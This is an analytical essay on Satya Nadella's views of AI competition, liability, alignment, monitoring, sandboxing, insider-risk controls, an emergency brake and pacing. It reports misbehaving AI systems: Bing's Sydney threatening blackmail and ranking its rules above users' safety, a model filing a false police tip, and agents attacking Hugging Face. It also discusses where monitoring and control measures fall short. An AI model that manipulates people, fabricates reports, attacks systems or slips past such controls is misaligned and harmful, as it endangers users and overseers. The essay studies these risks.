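Dwarkesh Patel's main objection was that AI could lack the features that kept earlier markets open to competition. In February 2025, he suggested that a company with AGI could use it to build better AI and so entrench its lead. Nadella answered that models will always need storage and ordinary computing as well as AI chips, so one company might not be able to dominate the whole market. That is a reason to expect Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, to survive, but it doesn't explain why there would be more than one leading model.

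Patel's second version relied on continual learning:

1. Most models today learn in training and then stay much the same while people use them. A model with human-level intelligence would also learn on the job, as people do.
2. Its maker could put copies into every kind of job at once.
3. Human workers can't merge their memories, but the copies could combine what they learned into one model.
4. The improved model would win more work, and so would learn more.
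5. A rival with fewer copies at work would fall further behind each time.

Nadella conceded that this scenario would be "game set match" but didn't expect it to happen everywhere at once. He agreed that continual learning would have some network effects, meaning that a model would gain from having more users. But he said that companies use many kinds of database for different purposes, and that they were already using several models for coding.

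The market for coding agents is a better comparison than databases, which don't learn from the other companies that use them. At the end of 2024 it was worth about $500 million a year, and GitHub Copilot had nearly all of it. A year later it was worth $5 billion to $6 billion, and Microsoft's share had fallen below a quarter, by Dylan Patel's estimates. Microsoft's head start hadn't locked customers in. But nobody was selling the kind of continual learner that Dwarkesh Patel described, so the example can't show what would happen if somebody did.

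Continual learning would also make it harder to turn a leading model into a commodity by copying it, because a rival's copy would lack what the original learned later.

Nadella could have given a better reply, that the loop works only if companies let the model's maker pool what its copies learn inside each of them, and a bank or a hospital could refuse.

### Human capital and token capital

In June 2026, in his essay "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable" and his interview with Stratechery, he advised every company to make the same refusal. He argued that a firm will have both human capital and token capital (AI of its own). Its tacit knowledge, the things its staff know how to do but have never written down, protects it from competitors. If a model that everybody can rent absorbs that knowledge, the firm has nothing to sell that its rivals can't also offer.

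Nadella's remedy is for each firm to have its own "hill-climbing machine". The firm writes private tests of what good work looks like, which he thinks may be the most important intellectual property it creates. It has several models attempt the work, then trains one of them on the firm's records until the results improve. The firm keeps the trained model for itself and can switch to a different underlying model later. Microsoft demonstrated this with Land O'Lakes, the American dairy and farm cooperative. Nadella said a model with 5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) achieved the same outcome there as one with 500 billion.

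Nadella told Stratechery that the world would need only two frontier models "if you believe there are only going to be two firms in the world." He expects at least as many firms as there are today, and thinks each will need its own token capital.

This is a better answer to Patel than the point about databases, because it would break the loop at the third step. But a firm that keeps its learning private also has to do without everyone else's. If pooling made the shared model much better, each firm would be tempted to join, even if all of them would be safer staying out. Nadella is betting that what makes a firm valuable is too specific to that firm for a shared model to supply. The Land O'Lakes result supports him for a narrow task, but it is weak evidence about a model that can learn the whole business.

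By November he was telling reporters that a single firm that did everything would mean the end of both the economy and democracy. He had raised the point about democracy in February 2025, when he told Patel that a stable democracy needs a return on labor and that "that 60% has to be revalued", apparently meaning labor's share of national income, which is roughly 60 percent in many rich countries. At the time he was describing a limit on deploying AI at all, whoever owned it, but in 2026 he tied the danger to a single owner.

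But spreading the ownership of AI across many firms doesn't guarantee workers anything. Suppose that ten thousand firms each trained an excellent private model and then laid off most of their staff. No model would dominate, but labor's share of income could still collapse, because token capital belongs to the firm and not to the people whose knowledge went into it. Competition would lower prices for customers, but people who had lived on their wages would need another income. Stratechery's interviewer half-jokingly proposed paying dividends to people who live near data centers, as an indirect way to introduce a universal basic income. Nadella said he was open to ideas about the dividend, but had an issue with basic income because he wanted people to have "real dignity in their work". He still needs to explain why firms would keep employing people, since owning a private model doesn't give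 them a reason to.

His argument about power is stronger. A company that did most of a country's work could threaten to stop, and a government that depended on it would have trouble taxing or regulating it. Having many owners reduces that danger even if wages fall.

### An argument that suits Microsoft

The obvious criticism is that Nadella is warning against a world in which Microsoft would do badly. Microsoft sells access to many companies' models through Azure, and it trailed the leading labs when he published the June essay. He told Stratechery that an ecosystem of many firms with their own AI gives Microsoft "a unique competitive angle". The timing is also awkward because Microsoft had held an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology until that April. Nadella also agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that the deepest customization works only with Microsoft's own models, so a firm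 that followed his advice to avoid depending on OpenAI or Anthropic could easily end up depending on Microsoft.

Arguing against a single dominant firm doesn't serve all of Nadella's interests, though. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an estimate that OpenAI accounts for about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue. If OpenAI became the dominant firm, Microsoft would profit as a shareholder and a supplier, at least for some years. Nadella was also arguing against single winners in 2024, when OpenAI was widely seen as the leader and Microsoft had exclusive rights to its models.

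Whatever his motive, Nadella argues convincingly that a single all-purpose firm would be dangerous, but less convincingly that the market will prevent one. Corporate buyers and open-source models can preserve competition while the best models are similarly capable. Patel asked what would happen once one model pulled ahead, and Nadella's answer depends on thousands of companies keeping their data to themselves even when sharing it might get them a better model.

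## Safety, human control and regulation

Spreading AI across many firms would limit any one owner's power, but each firm would still have to keep its AI under control. Nadella discussed the risk of losing control in a CBS interview in February 2023, the week Microsoft launched an AI chatbot in its Bing search engine. "Runaway A.I., if it happens, is a real problem," he said. Fortune described runaway AI as a hypothetical state in which AI becomes more intelligent than humans and dominates its creators. Nadella's solution was to "make sure it never runs away", which only restates the goal.

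Nadella said people should discuss what they use AI for before they discuss alignment, and that the first uses should be ones where humans are "unambiguously, unquestionably" in charge. A chatbot that writes drafts would qualify, because somebody has to read, edit and approve each draft. He answered "It's utopia" when CBS asked whether AI was leading to a better or bleaker future.

He was also impatient to release the product widely. He believed new technology, and AI especially, could be perfected only "in the market with real human feedback".

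### Sydney

Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, an internal code name. Soon after the launch, it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, in a two-hour conversation that it loved him and that he didn't love his wife. It told a user who had published its hidden instructions that its rules were "more important than not harming you", and it threatened a philosophy professor with blackmail. About ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and made the chatbot end the conversation if anyone asked about its feelings. The company said long sessions could confuse the model.

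The episode partly supports Nadella's case for learning from mistakes in the market. Public use exposed the fault, Microsoft fixed most of it within days, and anyone who felt threatened could close the window. But a user had apparently complained about Sydney's hostility on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022, during an early trial, so the company had a warning and released the chatbot anyway. This approach also requires that the mistakes be small. Sydney could only talk, whereas an agent with access to a company's bank account could do damage that a later fix would not undo.

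### "AI did that"

By February 2025 Nadella had a more developed argument, mostly about law. He started from the idea that AI always acts on authority delegated by some person. If AI causes harm, he argued, courts will look for a person or company to hold liable, and "no society is going to allow for some human to say, 'AI did that.'" He told Patel that nobody can deploy AI unless some human indemnifies it, or agrees to cover the losses. He expected this to slow deployment until the law had settled how much authority people could delegate. He thought a takeoff, in which AI improves itself faster than people can respond, might be a real problem, but that "the real problem will be in the courts" first.

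Some evidence supports this. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected almost exactly the defense Nadella had in mind. Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Microsoft had promised in September 2023 to defend business customers against copyright claims over Copilot's output, the sort of indemnity Nadella described.

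However, the tribunal acted after the chatbot had given its bad advice. Courts mostly award compensation for harm that has already happened. The threat of paying it makes companies careful, but a company that thinks the risk is worth taking can go ahead. Software companies have also used license terms for decades to limit what they owe when their products fail. Companies can therefore deploy AI before the courts settle the legal questions, as Microsoft and its competitors have been doing.

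Patel raised a different objection, that one of the world's many societies might have a more amenable legal system. "It doesn't have to happen in America, right?" he said. Nadella accepted that there would be rogue states and cyber criminals, but said that the world knows how to deal with them and doesn't tolerate them. He said he was glad there is a world order in which they face consequences.

This is too optimistic. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept building them through two decades of sanctions. Even a country that isn't a rogue might be permissive because it wants the investment or fears falling behind a rival, and other countries would find it hard to punish a large economy for lenient liability law. Sanctions also take years to work, and a takeoff by definition might not allow that much time.

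Liability has a deeper problem that Patel didn't raise. It influences the people who run an AI system, so it can prevent harm only while they can still control that system. A court order to shut down a model is useless if the company can no longer do so. And nobody can collect more in damages than the defendant owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. Its expected loss is $10 billion, so it has a good reason to spend billions on prevention. If the possible damage is $100 trillion, the expected loss to the world rises to $1 trillion, but the company's expected loss is still $10 billion because it can't lose more than it owns. Liability therefore gives the weakest incentive, relative to the harm, in the cases people mean by runaway AI.

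Nadella could reply that the fear of lawsuits makes companies act before any harm occurs, because boards and insurers insist on controls before a product is released. That is plausible for ordinary accidents. He also said in the same answer that developers have to get alignment to work "and be verifiable in some way", so he wasn't relying on the courts alone. But in that case the hard part is technical, and the law only gives companies a reason to work on it.

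### Monitoring and sandboxes

On the technical side, Patel brought up Sydney, which he called a charming, rather funny case of misalignment. He asked what would happen when swarms of agents worked on their own for weeks and were misaligned in similar ways, perhaps while coordinating with each other. He also asked how Microsoft would get it right when "the big one" came.

Nadella said Microsoft should set aside some of its computing power for alignment, but he didn't say how much. Even a stated share might not mean much, since OpenAI promised its alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 and reportedly never delivered it.

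Nadella put more emphasis on what happens after release. He said companies monitor software for attacks and faults while it runs, and would have to build similar engineering around AI. He preferred to deploy AI where Microsoft could govern the scope and scale of what it does. He said some of the remaining problems were "real science problems" and others were engineering problems.

Patel asked what minimum assurance he would want before letting an agent do weeks of work inside a random large company. Nadella named two thresholds. One was physical embodiment, such as putting the AI in a robot. The other was a guarantee that the agent stays in its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits what a program can reach. Patel objected that models were already out of the sandbox because they could search the web. Nadella replied that one could still control particular actions. For instance,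 the system can let an agent run code it wrote for a calculation once, then delete the code without letting the agent install it elsewhere.

This is sensible, and it doesn't require anyone to understand what happens inside the model. But the limits can make the agent less useful. An agent that does a financial analyst's job for three weeks needs access to the company's email and databases, and perhaps the power to approve payments, and each permission increases the harm it could do. Monitoring has a similar drawback. Someone has to notice one bad step among thousands of reasonable ones, and if a person must check them all, the agent hasn't saved much labor. Nadella's 2023 rule that a person should approve every draft avoided this problem, but by November 2025 he was describing agents that worked without a person directing each task.

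### The model as an insider

By October 2026 Nadella sounded less confident about alignment. In an interview with the news site Semafor, published on October 21, he said that scaling laws had worked "magically a lot better" than he imagined in 2018. Scaling laws are the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power. Alignment, by contrast, "seems elusive", he said, though he hoped researchers would solve it (Quasim).

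In a long post on X on October 10, Nadella had set out what companies should do in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed incidents in which their models acted in unintended ways. In one, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide case, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026). Nadella argued that companies shouldn't rely on the model makers' assurances. "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start," he wrote.

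Nadella reasoned that engineers can trace a fault in conventional software to a particular piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's behavior to its training data or to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Yet companies give these models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He therefore wanted firms to treat every frontier model, open or closed, as an insider risk, the term security staff use for employees who could do harm through malice, error or a hacked account. He wasn't calling the models malicious, and the risk of mistakes and hacking was enough for his argument.

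Companies already manage powerful insiders by checking identities, limiting privileges and keeping records. Nadella wanted these controls for AI to sit outside the model, with the model separate from both the software that runs its work and the actions it can take. He wrote that the aim was to keep "the supply of intelligence" apart from "the authority over it".

*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) lists the seven principles that follow from this. A company shouldn't depend on one model for an important result, or let a model check its own work. It should keep tamper-proof, human-readable records of what the model does, and should test the whole system continually, including against attacks. The company, not the model's maker, should decide what the model can access. Audits shouldn't depend on the model under review. An authorized person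 should always be able to pause the model or shut it down mid-task (the "emergency brake"). When something goes wrong, the company should quickly tell the people affected.

The best feature of this plan is that it doesn't require solving alignment first. Limits on access work much the same way whether a model has bad goals, has made a mistake or has been hijacked by an attacker. Nadella also called it "non-negotiable" that models show their reasoning, but admitted that this isn't enough, because nobody yet knows how to make the reasoning a model shows reliably faithful.

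The comparison with employees has limits, though. Fear of losing their jobs or going to prison keeps most employees from stealing, but those threats don't deter a model. Employees also differ from one another, whereas a firm may run thousands of copies of one model, so a trick that fools one copy will probably fool them all. Using several models helps, but less than one might expect if they were trained on much the same data.

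The brake Nadella describes works only if somebody realizes in time that they need it, and an agent can copy a database in the time it takes a manager to read an alert. Stopping an agent partway through a payment could also leave money debited from one account but not paid to anyone. The most important limit is that the brake is for customers, who could not use it to stop a model that escaped from a lab during training.

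In February 2025 Nadella said that developers must get alignment to work, verifiably, and that nobody could deploy systems that were out of control. If alignment still has not been achieved, either outside controls are a good enough substitute or companies, including Microsoft, have deployed agents too early. Nadella evidently believes the controls are good enough. He may be right about today's office agents, whose work a company can confine to its own systems, but relying on outside controls is much riskier for anything close to the superintelligence that Suleyman says nobody knows how to contain.

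Microsoft also sells these controls. Nadella discussed Agent 365, a product for managing and governing AI agents, in the Semafor interview, and every company that takes his advice is a possible customer. This commercial interest doesn't make the advice wrong, since banks and hospitals would need similar controls anyway.

### What he said about rules

Nadella has said less about regulation than his company has. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he said that the world would no longer put up with technology companies that hadn't thought through safety, equity and trust. He also called a global approach to regulating AI very desirable, because the challenges were global and needed common norms and standards. He didn't propose a particular law. In February 2025, he told Patel that there was no "social permission" for releasing something harmful, which is a prediction about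 public reaction rather than a request for legislation.

Nadella did not sign the best-known public warning of the period, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published it in May 2023. Altman, Amodei and Suleyman signed it, as did two senior Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz. The absence of Nadella's signature is weak evidence of his views, because he had told CBS three months earlier that runaway AI was a real problem, and chief executives of large public companies have many reasons not to sign such statements.

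Microsoft's corporate proposals went further. In May 2023 Brad Smith, the company's president, called for a government agency to license the most capable models and a law requiring "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid. Nadella's emergency brake of 2026 is similar, but Smith wanted governments to require the brake, while Nadella was advising companies to install one. Smith was still arguing for regulation that October, when he complained that milk was more regulated than AI (Leong 2026, *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI*).

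In July 2023, Microsoft also published a set of voluntary commitments (Microsoft, 2023). In one, it promised that before releasing any "new and highly capable" model it had trained itself, it would have at least one independent expert test the model for dangerous capabilities, and would share a summary of the results with "key stakeholders". Microsoft relied on OpenAI for its best models at the time, so this required little of the company. The promise became more relevant once Microsoft began training large models of its own, but which of them count as "highly capable" is open to argument.

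### Deliberate pacing

Nadella made his clearest statement about the speed of AI development on September 13, 2026. The day before, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay with a plan for slowing AI down. According to a summary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Amodei had two main reasons. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, so its abilities could grow faster than anyone's understanding of them. The second was that OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The damage was limited, but Amodei feared what a more capable system would do if it were just as misaligned.

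He wanted companies to leave enough time between advances for alignment work and outside testing, but he didn't ask them to stop training models. His one promise on Anthropic's behalf was to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. In the rest of the plan, as *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) describes it, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards that limit the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with easy cases such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

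Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google had backed calls for a slowdown before Nadella commented, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026). Nadella wrote in a post that if AI "is not helping humanity and under human control, it's not worth pursuing". He welcomed "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right and supported "embedded evaluators", the independent testers in Amodei's plan.

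IANS's *AI not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity* (2026) quotes the conditions Nadella attached. The benefits of AI had to spread faster, across countries, communities and companies, and both closed and open-source models had to be able to thrive. Firms had to keep control of their own knowledge and avoid depending on a single provider. A "handful of entities" must not control advanced capabilities, so other countries, companies and academics needed representation.

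These are familiar positions of his, but his position on open-source models is hard to reconcile with pacing. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can copy them, and neither the developer nor an evaluator at its office can take them back. If the leading labs slow down while open models keep improving, the open models catch up, and the world reaches the same level of capability somewhat later, with less control over it. Nadella could reply that the purpose of pacing is to give safety researchers that extra time. But this requires the makers of open models to slow down at some point too, so a pacing agreement would have to include them, and every additional party makes agreement harder. A slowdown among the leading labs would also suit Microsoft, which was trying to catch up with them.

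Nadella didn't say how much slower development should be, who would decide, or what would have to happen before it sped up again. Other supporters hadn't settled these questions either. Executives had said that a joint slowdown would need the government's consent because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. That weekend, however, Trump called the doomsday scenarios exaggerated. Suleyman told Fortune that labs had discussed embedded evaluators for years without settling who would count as neutral, what the evaluators would do or when they would start. He also declined to say whether Microsoft would join any safety pact.

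### The draft Code

On September 14, the day after Nadella's post, Suleyman's division, Microsoft AI, published a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Suleyman described it as a kind of constitution for the company's future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Its premise is that "people matter more than AI". Under the draft, a model must not resist or evade a human who interrupts, corrects or shuts it down, and it must not widen its own task or adopt goals that nobody gave it. It should not imitate consciousness or encourage emotional dependence, and it should help users find human company if they plainly need it. Microsoft writes that it is willing to give up some generality, autonomy or capability to keep its models under control, although Huxiu notes that Microsoft also predicts in the draft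 that AI will outperform people at most tasks within ten years.

Writing a rule that a model must accept being shut down is much easier than training a model that always does. This is the alignment problem, and a month later Nadella was calling alignment elusive. The Code and the October post make more sense together, because the Code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave and the post is based on the assumption that they might not. The Code covers only the models that Microsoft builds. Models from other companies that Microsoft sells through Azure follow their makers' rules.

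None of this requires Microsoft to slow down. In his September post, Nadella welcomed pacing but didn't promise any, and he gave no date for letting evaluators into Microsoft, as Amodei had offered to do at Anthropic. The Code, which Microsoft wrote and can change, was a draft for six weeks of public consultation. Microsoft hadn't trained its existing models on it, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act do bind Microsoft, but they apply regardless of Nadella's statements.
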